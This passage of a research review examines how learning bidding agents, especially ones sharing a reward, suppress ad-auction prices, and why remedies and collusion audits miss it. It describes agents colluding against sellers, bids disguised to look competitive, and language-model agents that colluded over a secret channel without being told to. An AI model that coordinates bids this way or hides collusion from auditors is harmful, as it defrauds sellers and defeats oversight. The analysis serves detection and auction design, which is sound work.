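Agents can also have separate goals but share a coordinator. In the model of Guan, Zhang and colleagues, the coordinator lets only the agent with the highest value bid. The model covers an agency that bids for several advertisers, and also a large advertiser with many ads eligible for the same space. No agent may pay more in total than the value it wins. A stricter return-on-spend target reduces to this constraint when all values are divided by the target. The agents have not learned to hold back, and their goals give them no reason to.

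Coordination is certain to be profitable only if Δ, the average saving minus the possible loss, is zero or more. A group of three with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 barely meets this condition when the outside bids average 0.6, which gives a Δ of 0.025.

The proof that coordination helps agents keep to their return-on-spend limit compares coordinated and independent bidding with honest bidding. Agents that independently bid above their values never make more profit than they would if the whole group bid honestly, because the extra impressions they win cost more than they are worth. Coordination removes the group's second-highest bid, which saves money whenever that bid would have set the price. At worst, the chosen agent also wins every impression whose outside bid is above its value, and loses money on each. Δ is the saving minus this loss. If Δ isn't negative, each agent expects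 at least as much profit as with honest bidding, and therefore at least as much as with independent bidding.

Coordination never lowers the group's total value in the long run if the agents use standard algorithms that bid (1 + 1/λ) × v. Here v is the agent's value for the impression, and λ is a number that the agent adjusts after each auction. With λ = 1, for example, the agent bids twice its value. A profitable win lowers λ, which raises later bids, and a loss-making win raises λ, which lowers them. Guan, Zhang and colleagues also proved that if Δ is zero or more, no other way of coordinating the bids wins more in the long run.

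λ falls towards zero, so the chosen agent's bids grow without limit. The group bids very large sums but pays only the outside bid. A seller who checked the winning bids for collusion would find nothing suspicious.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues did not report the seller's revenue, but it cannot exceed the highest outside bid when the group enters only one bid. The seller therefore earns little when outside bids are low. In a simulation with five agents of different kinds and outside bids averaging 0.2, coordination barely changed the value the group won per auction, from 0.814 to 0.819, but it reduced the group's payments, calculated as value minus profit, from 0.876 to 0.200.

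That simulation also used agents whose values came from different distributions. In this case Δ ≥ 0 guarantees only that the group's total profit rises, and some members may do worse than before. Guan, Zhang and colleagues suggest that members could redistribute the extra profit, much like the side payments in a human bidding ring.

The incentive to cheat also returns. In the simulation with two similar agents, the group went from a small loss to a profit of 0.220 per auction. Agents that only maximise value can use profit only to cover overpriced impressions, so a silenced agent would gain by bidding if it could. The chosen agent's high bids would make this expensive, but the coordinator is what prevents it. If each agent's reward were the group's total value, the agents would not have this reason to resist the rule.

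### Agents trained on their own rewards

Low prices can arise even without an agreement, a coordinator or a common reward. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) let two learning algorithms bid against each other for an item worth 1 to both. Each chose from 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95. In a single auction, the only equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95, whether the winner pays its own bid or the other bidder's.

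Each bidder used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of the long-run profit from every possible bid. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and now and then tries another at random. After each auction it updates the estimate for the bid it made:

new Q = 0.95 × old Q + 0.05 × (profit + 0.99 × highest Q).

The bidders kept no record of earlier auctions apart from these estimates, so they could not learn a rule such as "bid high if the other bidder bid high last time".

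Banchio and Skrzypacz repeated the experiment 1,000 times with 1,000,000 auctions in each run. In second-price auctions both bidders settled on 0.95. In first-price auctions they settled on much lower bids, which varied from run to run, and the seller earned 0.24 per auction on average.

They then tested several explanations. One was that bidding high might be easier to learn in a second-price auction because it is always safe there. But bidding also became competitive when the price was a weighted average of the two bids with most of the weight on the losing bid, even though no bid in those auctions is best against every opponent. Another was that bidders in first-price auctions might miss the few profitable alternatives to a low bid. Restricting the bidders' exploration to one step up or down made these alternatives easy to find but changed little. When the bidders started at 0.40 and explored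 enough, bids still rose to the top in second-price auctions and stayed low in first-price ones.

The best-supported explanation is that the winner of a first-price auction profits most by winning by as little as possible. Suppose two agents both bid 0.20 and share the wins, for an average profit of 0.40 each. One finds that 0.25 wins every time and earns 0.75. The other now earns nothing and tries different bids until it also reaches 0.25. They then share the wins again, but the average profit is only 0.375. Both still have a higher estimate for 0.20 from when they shared wins at that price, so they gradually return to it. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the other's bid, so it has no reason to lower a bid that was higher than it needed to win. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial push towards lower bids, second-price auctions also ended with bids below the competitive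 level.

The bidders continued to move among low bids in a test of 100 million auctions in which exploration never stopped, so this cycle doesn't depend on exploration ending too early. Prices stayed above the lowest possible bid of 0.05 because experiments near that bid can only lead to higher ones. Adding a third bidder raised revenue in first-price auctions but did not bring it to the competitive level.

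Telling the bidders the winning bid after each auction removed most of the problem. In 500 simulated runs, revenue rose close to the competitive level. A bidder that knows the winning bid can calculate what each of its possible bids would have earned. Once its rival has moved to 0.25, the bidder learns that 0.20 would have earned nothing, and it lowers its old estimate for that bid before the two can return to bidding less. Google began giving buyers similar information when it moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions.

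Later work shows how much the result depends on the algorithm. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) varied the auction format, the number of bidders and the learning settings together. With Q-learning and constant values, the format made almost no difference. First-price auctions earned less than second-price ones with contextual bandits, which estimate the payoff of each bid from features of the situation. First-price auctions earned more with pacing algorithms, which scale bids to make a budget last. Pacing is much closer than Q-learning to what advertising platforms use, so the figure of 0.24 is a poor guide to first-price ad auctions. Rawat measured shortfalls in revenue but did not investigate their cause, and a tight budget can reduce revenue without any collusion.

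The evidence on language models comes mostly from pricing. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether agents that reach high prices would punish a rival for cheating. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the other agent's response with what it did in the original. Q-learning agents responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the cheat lost money. Of nine language models given instructions but no training, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts.

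Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, and the models' pricing depended heavily on the training partner. A model with 0.6 billion parameters that trained against copies of itself, with each copy rewarded for its own profit, ended near the competitive price and ignored its rival. When it trained against a program that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices at the monopoly level but never punished a cut. When it trained against a program that undercut it, it learned to match the cuts, but the threat of matching was strong enough to deter a 10% cut in only four of nine runs. The monopoly-pricing agents and the matching agents earned the same profits when each played against its own copy.

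In a trading game, the same small model did learn a habit from its copies that looked like collusion. It earned about 15% more than in competitive equilibrium, roughly what a cartel would earn, but it did not respond when a rival deviated, and it traded the same way when it was alone in the market. Low bidding under a shared reward is more like this habit than like a cartel, because neither depends on a threat. The habit is less stable than low bidding, though, because a trader with its own reward could have earned more by deviating, whereas an agent with a shared reward can't.

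### Which cures carry over

Several remedies for collusion between separately trained agents make them respond to immediate profit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) defines a broad class of learners that do this. A domination-avoiding learner almost never makes an empirically dominated choice, meaning one for which some other choice would have earned strictly more in nearly every round so far. Many standard algorithms qualify, including fictitious play, which always gives the best response to the opponents' past behaviour. Q-learning does not, because it takes future profits into account and can learn to avoid a price cut that raises immediate profit but starts a price war later.

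Their main theorem applies to any finite game in which all the players are domination-avoiding learners. Suppose we remove every choice that earns strictly less than some other choice whatever the opponents do, then repeat the process with the choices that remain. Over time, the learners almost never make any of the removed choices. In a standard pricing game with two sellers, the only prices left are close to the competitive one.

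Nothing in the theorem requires individual rewards, so it also covers agents that share one. What it guarantees can then be the opposite of a cure. Let A and B, with values of $10 and $8, each bid either $7 or $1 in a second-price auction, with ties broken at random. The rewards are averages:

| A's bid | B's bid | Price | A's profit | B's profit | Shared reward (value won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
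| $7 | $7 | $7 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $9 |
| $7 | $1 | $1 | $9.00 | $0 | $10 |
| $1 | $7 | $1 | $0 | $7.00 | $8 |
| $1 | $1 | $1 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $9 |

If each agent learns from its own profit, bidding $7 is better for both, whatever the other bids, so the price is $7. Under the shared reward, $7 is still better for A, but $1 is now better for B. Domination-avoiding agents will therefore learn to bid $7 and $1, and the seller gets $1. If they can also bid $4, the theorem rules out B's bid of $7 but neither of its lower bids, so the price will be $1 or $4.

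*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* by Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) attacks the threat of punishment directly. Their method, CURB, compares how an agent acts after its rival has cooperated and after it has cheated. It subtracts from the agent's reward

λ × ½ Σ |P(a | cheated) − P(a | cooperated)|,

where P(a | …) is the probability that the agent takes action a in each case, the sum is over all its actions, and λ here sets the size of the penalty. An agent that cuts its price 90% of the time after a cheat and 10% of the time otherwise would pay a penalty of 0.8λ. One that acts the same way in both cases pays nothing.

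Sivachandran and Paleja proved that a large enough penalty rules out every stable outcome that depends on threats. The proof assumes two players with a finite set of actions, a fixed pattern of cooperation, and policies that depend only on a limited record of past play. The agents must also see what their rivals did. In experiments, CURB substantially reduced collusion between Q-learning agents that competed on price or on quantity.

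Ad auctions have far more than two bidders, and Wen and colleagues' agents did not see each other's bids. But even if all of CURB's assumptions held, it would not stop agents from bidding low because of a shared reward. An agent that always bids a hundredth of its value does not react to what its rivals did in the previous round, so its penalty is zero. Sivachandran and Paleja designed the penalty to spare agents that repeat an equilibrium of the single-round game, and low bidding can be such an equilibrium when agents share a reward. It would then not count as collusion under their definition, which requires punishment and an outcome that is worse for the third party, here the seller, than the single-round equilibrium.

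Tran and Yu's test has the same limitation. If they forced B to outbid A in a copy of the auction, A would have no reason to retaliate, and B's winnings would rise. They would correctly conclude that nobody was enforcing a cartel, but the seller would still earn very little.

Revealing the winning bid wouldn't help either. It worked for Banchio and Skrzypacz because each bidder could see that it would have earned more by bidding higher. When the reward is the total value won, B sees that any bid below A's would have left the reward at $10 and any bid above it would have reduced the reward to $8, so B learns sooner not to outbid A.

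Sellers facing human rings may do better to reveal less. In *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, Marshall and Marx show that hiding the identities of registered bidders can let the winning member avoid paying its partners, which makes the ring harder to form. They describe three timber companies that rigged a US government sale in 1985. The winner, Astoria Plywood, never handed over the logs it had promised the other two, and the head of one of them became the government's main witness at the trial. Hiding identities can't set agents with a shared reward against each other in this way, because they don't owe each other payments.

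Adding bidders can also raise prices when agents share a reward, but only if the new bidders come from outside the shared policy. The bidders in Rawat's experiments all worked for themselves. Going from the low to the high number of bidders raised revenue by 11% to 29% of its average in most settings, and no other factor mattered as much unless the bidders had budgets. But another agent with the same shared reward would not compete with the existing ones. An outside bidder with a value of $6 would raise the price that A pays from $3 to $6, however the agents had learned to bid.

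## What cooperative bidding agents did in experiments

A shared reward permits low prices, and some versions of it favour them, but how far prices fall in practice has to be measured by experiment. Wen and colleagues measured this most directly by comparing the seller's revenue under individual and shared rewards, neither of which subtracted payments.

### Two agents in a simulated market

In the first experiment, two agents bid against each other in a simulated auction. Both drew their values for each impression from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Wen and colleagues varied the total budget and how the agents divided it, and trained each pair for 50,000 episodes, or simulated days. These were the results at the largest total budget:

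| Division of the budget | Revenue, individual rewards | Revenue, shared reward | Welfare, individual rewards | Welfare, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent has most of it | 69 | 28 | 57 | 64 |
| Equal | 85 | 26 | 56 | 64 |
| The other agent has most of it | 71 | 30 | 58 | 64 |

The shared reward raised welfare by 10% to 14% and cut revenue by 58% to 69%.

Welfare rose because budgets no longer determined which agent won. With individual rewards and 70% of the budget, the first agent won impressions worth 36 to 41, depending on the total budget, and the second won impressions worth 16 to 21. The richer agent was buying impressions that the poorer one valued more. Under the shared reward, an agent with 30% of the budget won impressions worth 20 to 30, compared with 16 to 22 under individual rewards.

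Only part of the fall in revenue comes from agents saving budget for later auctions, which is how Wen and colleagues explain the low bids. The competing agents spent 85 when they had equal budgets, so the total budget was at least 85. The cooperating agents had the same total budget but spent 26 to 30, leaving about two thirds of it unused when the episode ended and the money became worthless.

The competing agents were also a high baseline, because an agent whose reward ignores payments will bid above its value if its budget allows. If Wen and colleagues measured revenue and welfare in the same units, the competing agents paid 69 to 85 for impressions worth 56 to 58 to them. Two agents that bid their values, and stayed out when the value was negative, would pay about 27% of the value they won, or 17 on a welfare of 64. The cooperating agents paid more than that, so their bids were low compared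 with what the same software bid when it competed, but not compared with truthful bidding. The comparison with competing agents is the one that matters to a platform choosing between the two rewards.

### A replay of Alibaba's search auctions

The second experiment used a six-hour log of Alibaba's search auctions from November 2020. It covered 705,140 impressions, with nearly 400 ads competing for each. Wen and colleagues trained on a random sample of one impression in 150 and tested on another sample of the same size. They sorted the advertisers into three groups by whether they wanted clicks, purchases or additions to shopping carts. Each group had one agent, which set a new average bid every simulated minute. To calculate welfare, they divided each group's winnings by the maximum it could have won and added the three results.

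Wen and colleagues ran the test once with equal budgets and once with unequal ones, where one group had 1.5 times the average budget and another had half the average. The table gives averages over three training runs. Its third row shows results for agents that each learned separately, as if all other advertisers would keep their manual bids, and then bid against each other.

| Bids | Revenue, equal budgets | Welfare, equal budgets | Revenue, unequal budgets | Welfare, unequal budgets |
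|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | 86.8 | 104.1 | 85.0 | 99.6 |
| Shared reward | 66.9 | 104.3 | 52.9 | 103.0 |
| Agents trained against manual bids | 68.3 | 101.0 | 75.5 | 97.0 |
| Manual bids | 16.9 | 64.5 | 16.9 | 64.5 |

With equal budgets, the shared reward cut the platform's revenue by 23% and barely raised welfare. The welfare gain of 0.2 was far smaller than the standard deviations, which were 2.3 with the shared reward and 0.8 with individual rewards, and each group won about as much as it did with individual rewards. With unequal budgets, the shared reward raised welfare by about 3% but cut revenue by 38%.

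Revenue from the cooperating agents varied a good deal across only three runs. With equal budgets, its standard deviation was 10.2, compared with 1.2 for the competing agents. The averages differed by 19.9, about twice the larger standard deviation, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The agents trained against manual bids had no common reward, yet with equal budgets they earned the platform hardly more than the cooperating agents did. Manual bids were low, so these agents had little reason to learn to bid high. Low revenue alone therefore does not show that agents are cooperating. The result with unequal budgets is better evidence, because the cooperating agents earned the platform 30% less than the agents trained against manual bids.

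Even the cooperating agents brought in three to four times as much income as manual bids. A platform that switched from manual bidding to cooperating agents and got similar results would earn more, and would notice the lost income only if it compared them with competing agents. Wen and colleagues later ran a live test of their system on Taobao, but the version they tested already included remedies for low bidding, so the test did not measure the effect of a purely shared reward.

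### Refineries bidding for pollution permits

A smaller experiment from outside advertising isolates the effect of the reward more clearly. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) simulates two oil refineries that need permits to emit greenhouse gases. Each day a seller offers 15,000 permits in second-price auctions, in five lots of 3,000. One refinery pollutes half as much as the other for the same output, so it can make more fuel with the same permits.

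Each refinery was a Q-learning agent that could see only how many permits both had won so far. It chose from about 170 bids between $0 and $8.4 million. Ng and colleagues ran the experiment with three rewards and kept the random seed and all the learning settings the same:

- When each agent's reward was its own profit, the average price settled at about $100 per permit.
- When both agents received the winner's profit, the price fell to zero.
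- When one agent's profit counted as the other's loss, the price ended up fluctuating around $550.

The agents did not communicate, but the policy they learned from the shared reward resembles that of human bidding rings in which only one member bids. Both agents bid zero for the first lot, and chance decided who got it. The agent that had won the first lot bid zero again for the second so that the other could win it at no cost. They then divided the last three lots in a fixed order.

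The refineries' gain from sharing a reward came entirely at the seller's expense. Ng and colleagues calculated that if each refinery always bid the full amount that the next lot would add to its earnings, the seller would collect $11.2 million, or about $750 per permit, and the refineries would keep $8.4 million. With the shared reward, the refineries kept $19.5 million and the seller got nothing. The total gain from the permits was the same in both cases because the cleaner refinery always ended up with 9,000 permits and the other with 6,000.

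Agents with individual rewards lowered the price from $750 to $100, so most of the fall did not require a shared reward. Agents with a shared reward lowered it to zero. This shared reward subtracted payments, unlike the one that Wen and colleagues used. The experiment confirms that such a reward can drive the price to zero when there is no floor price and no outside bidder. It used only two agents and one random seed, so it gives little idea of how often this would happen in a larger market.

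### Higher sales at Taobao

Jin and colleagues also compared individual and shared rewards, but they measured the merchants' sales rather than the platform's income. Their final test used three groups of Taobao merchants. The table shows sales in yuan, averaged over repeated runs for the learning agents:

| Merchants | Manual bids | Individual rewards | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 231 | 1,590 | 1,185 |
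| Group 2 | 817 | 4,763 | 698 |
| Group 3 | 4,299 | 11,845 | 17,617 |
| Total | 5,347 | 18,199 | 19,501 |

The shared reward raised total sales by 7%, only slightly more than one standard deviation (1,144 yuan). The third group gained a lot, while the second lost 85% of its sales and ended up worse off than with manual bids.

Jin and colleagues also introduced the cooperating agents one at a time. Total sales rose from 5,347 yuan with none to 9,004 with one, 14,569 with two and 19,501 with all three. The researchers attributed the increase to growing coordination, but each step also replaced manual bids with learned ones. Agents that learned from individual rewards had reached 18,199 yuan without coordination, so learning probably accounts for most of the increase.

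This design was unlikely to reveal a loss of platform revenue, because the merchants spent almost their whole budgets whichever reward the agents had, but prices could still fall a lot. In the final test, the budgets were a third of the cost of unlimited manual bidding, which produced sales of 18,984 yuan on the same data. The cooperating agents produced slightly more sales with these budgets, so advertising cost per yuan of sales fell by about two thirds. Most of this fall also occurred with individual rewards. Jin and colleagues reported cost per click only for agents with individual rewards, so the separate effect of the shared reward on prices is unknown.

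With the shared reward, the merchants also spent nearly everything when their budgets covered the full cost of unlimited manual bidding. The agents could have cut bids enough to leave much of that money unspent, so this is evidence that a shared reward does not always lead to severe underbidding. If the untrained networks produced adjustments near zero, the agents began at the merchants' own bids, which may have helped them avoid underbidding. The test did not include budgets larger than the cost of unlimited manual bidding.

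### PlatformBid's report of bid suppression

Yang and colleagues built PlatformBid to compare bidding methods in simulated auctions among 48 advertisers. They state that advertisers may lower their bids together, "particularly in sparse-reward environments", where agents rarely observe a conversion (a purchase or another action the advertiser wants). They set a floor price in every run to prevent this, so they did not measure how far bids would fall without one. Their agents also learned from old bidding records to win conversions for their own advertisers, so any suppression of bids would be evidence about separately trained agents.

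The closest measure of revenue in their results is the share of budgets spent. When all the advertisers used a Decision Transformer, a neural network that predicts the next bid adjustment from past ones and a target result, they spent 96% of their budgets when conversions were frequent and 45% when they were rare. The low spending could be a sign of price suppression, but suppressed prices should have made conversions cheap, and the advertisers paid on average 35% more per conversion than their targets. Bad bidding seems at least as likely an explanation. A variant of the method with a different reward design spent 58% of the budgets and paid 19% less per conversion than the targets, which fits suppression better.

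Yang and colleagues suspected joint low bidding most strongly when half the advertisers used the original Decision Transformer and half used the variant. The variant did well in that setup and paid only 63% of its target cost. To test their suspicion, they raised the floor from 85% to 90% of past market prices. The average score of all advertisers then rose from 20.07 to 20.33 with the variant and fell from 24.35 to 20.71 with their own method, BidFlow. These figures contradict their statement that the score fell faster with the variant.

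Their main results, which used a floor of 80%, support them better. When the floor rose from 80% to 85%, the variant's average score fell from 36.26 to 20.07, while BidFlow's fell only from 26.51 to 24.35. The variant evidently relied on impressions that sold for little more than the lower floor. It is still unclear whether the two halves of the market had brought prices down together or the variant was just good at finding cheap impressions.

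Yang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues as having seen the same behavior in agents with similar networks and shared data, which isn't quite what Wen and colleagues found. Their competing agents, which differed from the cooperative ones in their reward, also shared a network and training data but still bid high.

### Sellers of electricity and public contracts

When the bidders are sellers, they cooperate by asking for high prices. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated British power generators that offer to keep capacity in reserve, with each trained separately on its own profit. If all 66 generators had raised their reserve bids to £150 per megawatt-hour together, they would have earned an extra £9.05 million a day. Any one of them could have gained at most £0.08 million by raising its bid alone. The trained agents earned only £0.56 million to £3.69 million a day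 more than they would have by bidding their true costs.

Pan and colleagues gave two reasons why agents in the day-ahead electricity market also missed a joint gain. An agent that sees only its own profit gets no signal of what the group could earn, and agents that explore separately almost never try high bids at the same time. A shared reward would remove the first problem but not necessarily the second. Coordination is easier in a second-price ad auction with no outside bidders, because the agent with the second-highest bid can lower the price by itself, at least until its bid drops below the third-highest.

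Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, studied public contracts that go to the lowest bidder. Each firm can ask for a fair price or a higher, collusive one, and a firm benefits from the higher price only if every firm asks for it. Agents trained on their own payoffs generally did not learn to coordinate. Suppose two equal firms can bid a fair price of 100 or a collusive price of 130. If both bid 130, each earns 65 on average, but either could earn 100 by undercutting the other. If each firm's reward were instead the total earned by both, undercutting would reduce it from 130 to 100. But firms that started at the fair price would still have to raise their bids at the same time to discover the gain. Sadoune and colleagues did not train agents on such a reward.

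A single learner that bids for several companies is the extreme case of a shared reward, because it has one policy and one total reward. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020) describes such an agent in a simulated electricity market. The average price depended on the agent's share of generating capacity, and a price cap at about twice the average market price greatly reduced the agent's influence. By the same logic, cooperating ad bidders should affect prices more when they face fewer outside bidders.

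### Did the agents learn to bid low?

When a reward does not depend on prices, agents may bid low only because nothing in their training raised their bids. Rawat describes a similar distinction in research on pricing algorithms, between genuine collusion, in which the algorithms learn to punish cheating, and spurious collusion, in which they explore too little to discover that they could do better.

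Starting values and exploration affect how Q-learning agents with individual rewards bid. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeats the first-price experiment of Banchio and Skrzypacz, whose bidders began with very optimistic estimates of what every bid would earn. When the estimates started at zero and the rate of exploration stayed constant, bids rose to the competitive level. The paper suggests that high estimates make low prices more stable because a bidder that expects large profits can get stuck at the low bids that produce them. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a theoretical result linking collusion between such algorithms to how much they explore.

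Wen and colleagues' agents began with random networks and random bids. In the replay of Alibaba's auctions, the share of random bids fell from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 of 3.5 million training steps. Agents began the same way under both kinds of reward, so the starting point alone can't explain why their revenues differed. But it could have mattered more under the shared reward, which does not push low bids back up.

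The variation between runs fits this explanation. With the shared reward and equal budgets, the standard deviation was 15% of average revenue but only 2% of average welfare, as one would expect if the reward determined who should win but left the price open. Revenue may also have kept falling with longer training. Under the fully shared reward, it was 57.5 after 2 million steps in Wen and colleagues' experiment on mixing the two rewards, and 52.9 after 3.5 million steps in the main test with the same unequal budgets, although a difference of this size could easily be chance.

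Random exploration alone can lead some agents to bid low. Suppose an agent's partner bids at random and values impressions at 5 on average. With a shared reward, the agent learns to bid as little as possible for an impression it values at 3 and as much as its budget allows for one it values at 8. With an individual reward, it would try to win both. So the shared reward lowers losing bids, which set the price, from the first stage of training, even if no agent has any use for the money it saves.

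An experiment could separate these explanations by training some teams of agents from high initial bids and others from low ones, with the same shared reward and ample budgets. If all the teams ended at the same low price, the reward would be pushing prices down. If they ended at different prices, the initial bids would be determining the seller's income. Wen and colleagues did not report such a test.

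## Why collusive solutions are hard to rule out

Longer training runs, larger networks and stronger algorithms, the usual fixes for bad behavior in agents, don't prevent low prices, because policies that keep prices low can score as well on the shared reward as any others.

### Low prices as a correct solution

Suppose again that an impression is worth $10 to A and $8 to B, and that each agent can bid any whole number of cents from $0 to $10. If the reward is the value won, all 500,500 pairs of bids in which A bids more than B earn the maximum reward of 10. The price is $7 or more in only 9% of these pairs, and below $1 in 19%. If an algorithm chose one of these optimal pairs at random, the average price would be $3.33. If the reward also subtracts payments, the best pairs are those in which B bids zero, so better optimisation makes the seller worse off.

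Measures of collusion can miss the problem for the same reason. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, audit teams of language-model agents that share a task, such as assigning software tickets or transferring hospital patients. They start from the nominal objective F, the score that the whole team is supposed to maximise. A coalition of two or more agents is Δ-collusive if

F(x*) − F(x′) ≥ Δ,

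where x* is the team's solution without collusion, x′ is the solution when the coalition makes its own choices, and Δ is some positive amount. The left-hand side is the regret, or how much the coalition costs the team. The definition suits agents with a second, hidden goal. When Nakamura and colleagues gave pairs of agents a secret channel, most of the 19 models they tested showed some tendency to collude without any instruction to do so.

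Bidding agents with a shared reward have no goal besides that reward. If F is the value of the item to whoever wins it, the regret is zero when A bids $10 and B bids 8 cents, even though the seller receives only 8 cents. If A bids $7 and B bids $8, the seller receives $7, but the regret is $2 because the item goes to B, who values it $2 less than A does. Nakamura and colleagues also have a language model read the agents' conversations for signs of collusion, but this check doesn't apply to the bidding agents because they don't have conversations.

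The definition allows an auditor to replace F with another function. An auditor who used one that includes revenue could detect low prices, but would have to decide how much revenue is normal.

### The unknown competitive price

In ad auctions, the competitive level of bids depends on what the bidders want and what else they can buy. The table shows what A would pay for the same impression in a second-price auction if A and B competed under different goals.

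| What both advertisers want | Highest bid B would make | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The most value minus payments | $8 | $8 |
| The most value, with $20 to spend and nothing else to buy | $20 | $20 |
| The most value, with at least $2 of value for each dollar spent | $4 | $4 |
| The most value, with $8 to spend and four equally good impressions coming up at $2 each | $2 | $2 |

A price of $3 would be too low by the first three standards and too high by the last. The platform also can't treat every low bid as a fault, because it introduced the shared reward partly to make agents save money for later.

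One possible standard is the revenue from the same agents trained on individual rewards. When budgets are ample, this corresponds to the second row. In the simulated market of Wen and colleagues, the competing agents appear to have paid more than their impressions were worth, so a platform that required cooperating agents to pay as much would be requiring advertisers to lose money.

The platform knows more than an outside observer because it has the advertisers' budgets and targets and predicts the value of each impression. But the right bid during the day also depends on evening prices, which the agents themselves determine. Agents with individual rewards would spend their leftover money in the evening and push prices up. If the agents share a reward, they may leave that money unspent, in which case the expectation of low evening prices turns out to be correct.

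Low revenue can also have causes other than collusion. Some ad exchanges reported large losses after they moved from second-price to first-price auctions, although standard theory predicts the same average revenue from both formats. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner) offers an explanation based on bidders that maximise return on investment, (v − p)/p, where v is the value of the impression and p its price. When the price of a $10 impression falls from $5 to $1, the winner's profit rises from $5 to $9, but its return rises from 1 to 9. Such a bidder therefore has a much stronger incentive to win at low prices than one that maximises profit.

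In a second-price auction, these bidders still do best to bid their values. In a first-price auction, they bid less than profit-maximising bidders at every value above the floor price, so the seller earns less. For two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a floor price of r, the equilibrium bid is

b(v) = v / (1 + ln(v/r)).

If r is 0.05, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.25, about half of what a profit-maximising bidder would bid. By this formula, the seller earns 0.18 per auction on average, 45% less than the 0.34 earned in a second-price auction, even though the bidders are not colluding. With five bidders, the seller earns only 6% less.

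The competitive price can even be the lowest one possible. Suppose bids must be multiples of 0.05, the minimum is 0.05, and one of two bidders always bids the minimum. If the other values the impression at 1 and also bids 0.05, it wins half the time with a return of 19, or 9.5 on average. If it bids 0.10, it always wins, but its return is only 9. Bidding 0.05 is also better at lower values, so both bidders bid the minimum whatever the impression is worth to them. An auditor who saw only the bids would probably suspect collusion, even though each bidder is maximizing only its own return.

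Bichler and his co-authors therefore used three bidders in their simulations. Over 10 million auctions, three standard learning algorithms, and mixtures of them, ended close to the competitive equilibrium. A draft from December 2024, also titled *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, went further, concluding that algorithmic collusion is the exception. Banchio and Skrzypacz had found low bids, but these disappeared when Q-learning agents bid against other kinds of algorithm. The published version says that its results don't make collusion unlikely in real ad markets, where demand changes and agents have budgets to manage.

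These bidders all worked for themselves, so the results can't tell us how agents with a shared reward would behave. But they show that low revenue in first-price auctions is weak evidence of collusion when bidders care about return on investment, because that goal alone can lower bids. It can't explain low revenue in second-price auctions, where bidders with the same goal still bid their full value.

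A group could use an observer's uncertainty about its members' values to hide its low bids. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) models an agency that bids for several advertisers to maximise their total profit, while other advertisers bid independently. In one version, the agency may only make bids that could be mistaken for competitive ones by an observer who knows the independent advertisers' values but not those of the agency's clients.

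In their example, five advertisers compete for four positions in a GSP auction. The agency represents advertisers 1 and 3.

| Advertiser | Value per click | Clicks received | Competitive bid | Bid with the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (agency) | $5 | 20 | above $3.15 | above $2.90 |
| 2 | $4 | 10 | $3.15 | $2.90 |
| 3 (agency) | $3 | 5 | $2.30 | $1.80 |
| 4 | $2 | 2 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| 5 | $1 | 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

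The agency bids for advertiser 3 as if a click were worth $2 instead of $3. The bids in the last column are the same bids that competing advertisers with values of $5, $4, $2, $2 and $1 would make, so the observer has no grounds for suspicion. Revenue falls from $96 to $86.

### What auction rules can prevent

If new auction rules made low bids unprofitable, there would be no need to recognise them. But the choice between the standard formats makes little difference in this example. The main alternative to GSP is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each advertiser for the value that the others lose because it takes part. VCG also earns $96 from the five competing advertisers and $86 with the agency. Decarolis and colleagues found that GSP can do worse than VCG, both in revenue and in putting the ads in the right order, if the agency doesn't need to disguise its bids.

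*Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) calls an auction t-truthful if no group of up to t bidders can raise its total expected profit by bidding anything other than its members' true values, whatever the other bidders do and even if members of the group can pay each other. The paper proves that for any t of two or more, only posted-price auctions are t-truthful. In these auctions, the seller in effect makes each bidder a take-it-or-leave-it offer before seeing any bids, so a bidder's chance of winning depends only on its own bid.

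The proof relies on a bidder losing very little from a small lie when honesty is its best policy. Suppose a small lie by B raises A's profit. Typically, if B halves the lie, A's gain falls by half, but B's loss falls by about three quarters. For a small enough lie, A gains more than B loses, and the two can share the difference. Goldberg and Hartline make this exact by splitting a change in B's bid into k equal steps. If no such deal is profitable, A's total gain cannot exceed the size of the change times the change in B's chance of winning, divided by k. Since k can be as large as we like, A's gain must be zero.

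A seller that knows nothing about the bidders' values can lose most of its potential revenue by posting a price. Goldberg and Hartline consider a product that can be copied without limit, such as a digital file, and buyers with values between 1 and h. In the worst case, a posted price earns at most 1/ln h of what the best single price would have earned, which is 22% when h is 100. In their proof, all buyers have the same random value, which exceeds any given v with probability 1/v. A price of 2 then sells half the time and a price of 50 sells one time in fifty, so every price earns 1 per buyer on average, while a seller who knew the value would earn an average of 5.6 per buyer when h is 100.

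Some auctions meet the condition only with high probability. They rely on rounded summaries of all the bids. A few bidders acting together can rarely change these summaries, but a team of agents that places most of the bids could do so easily.

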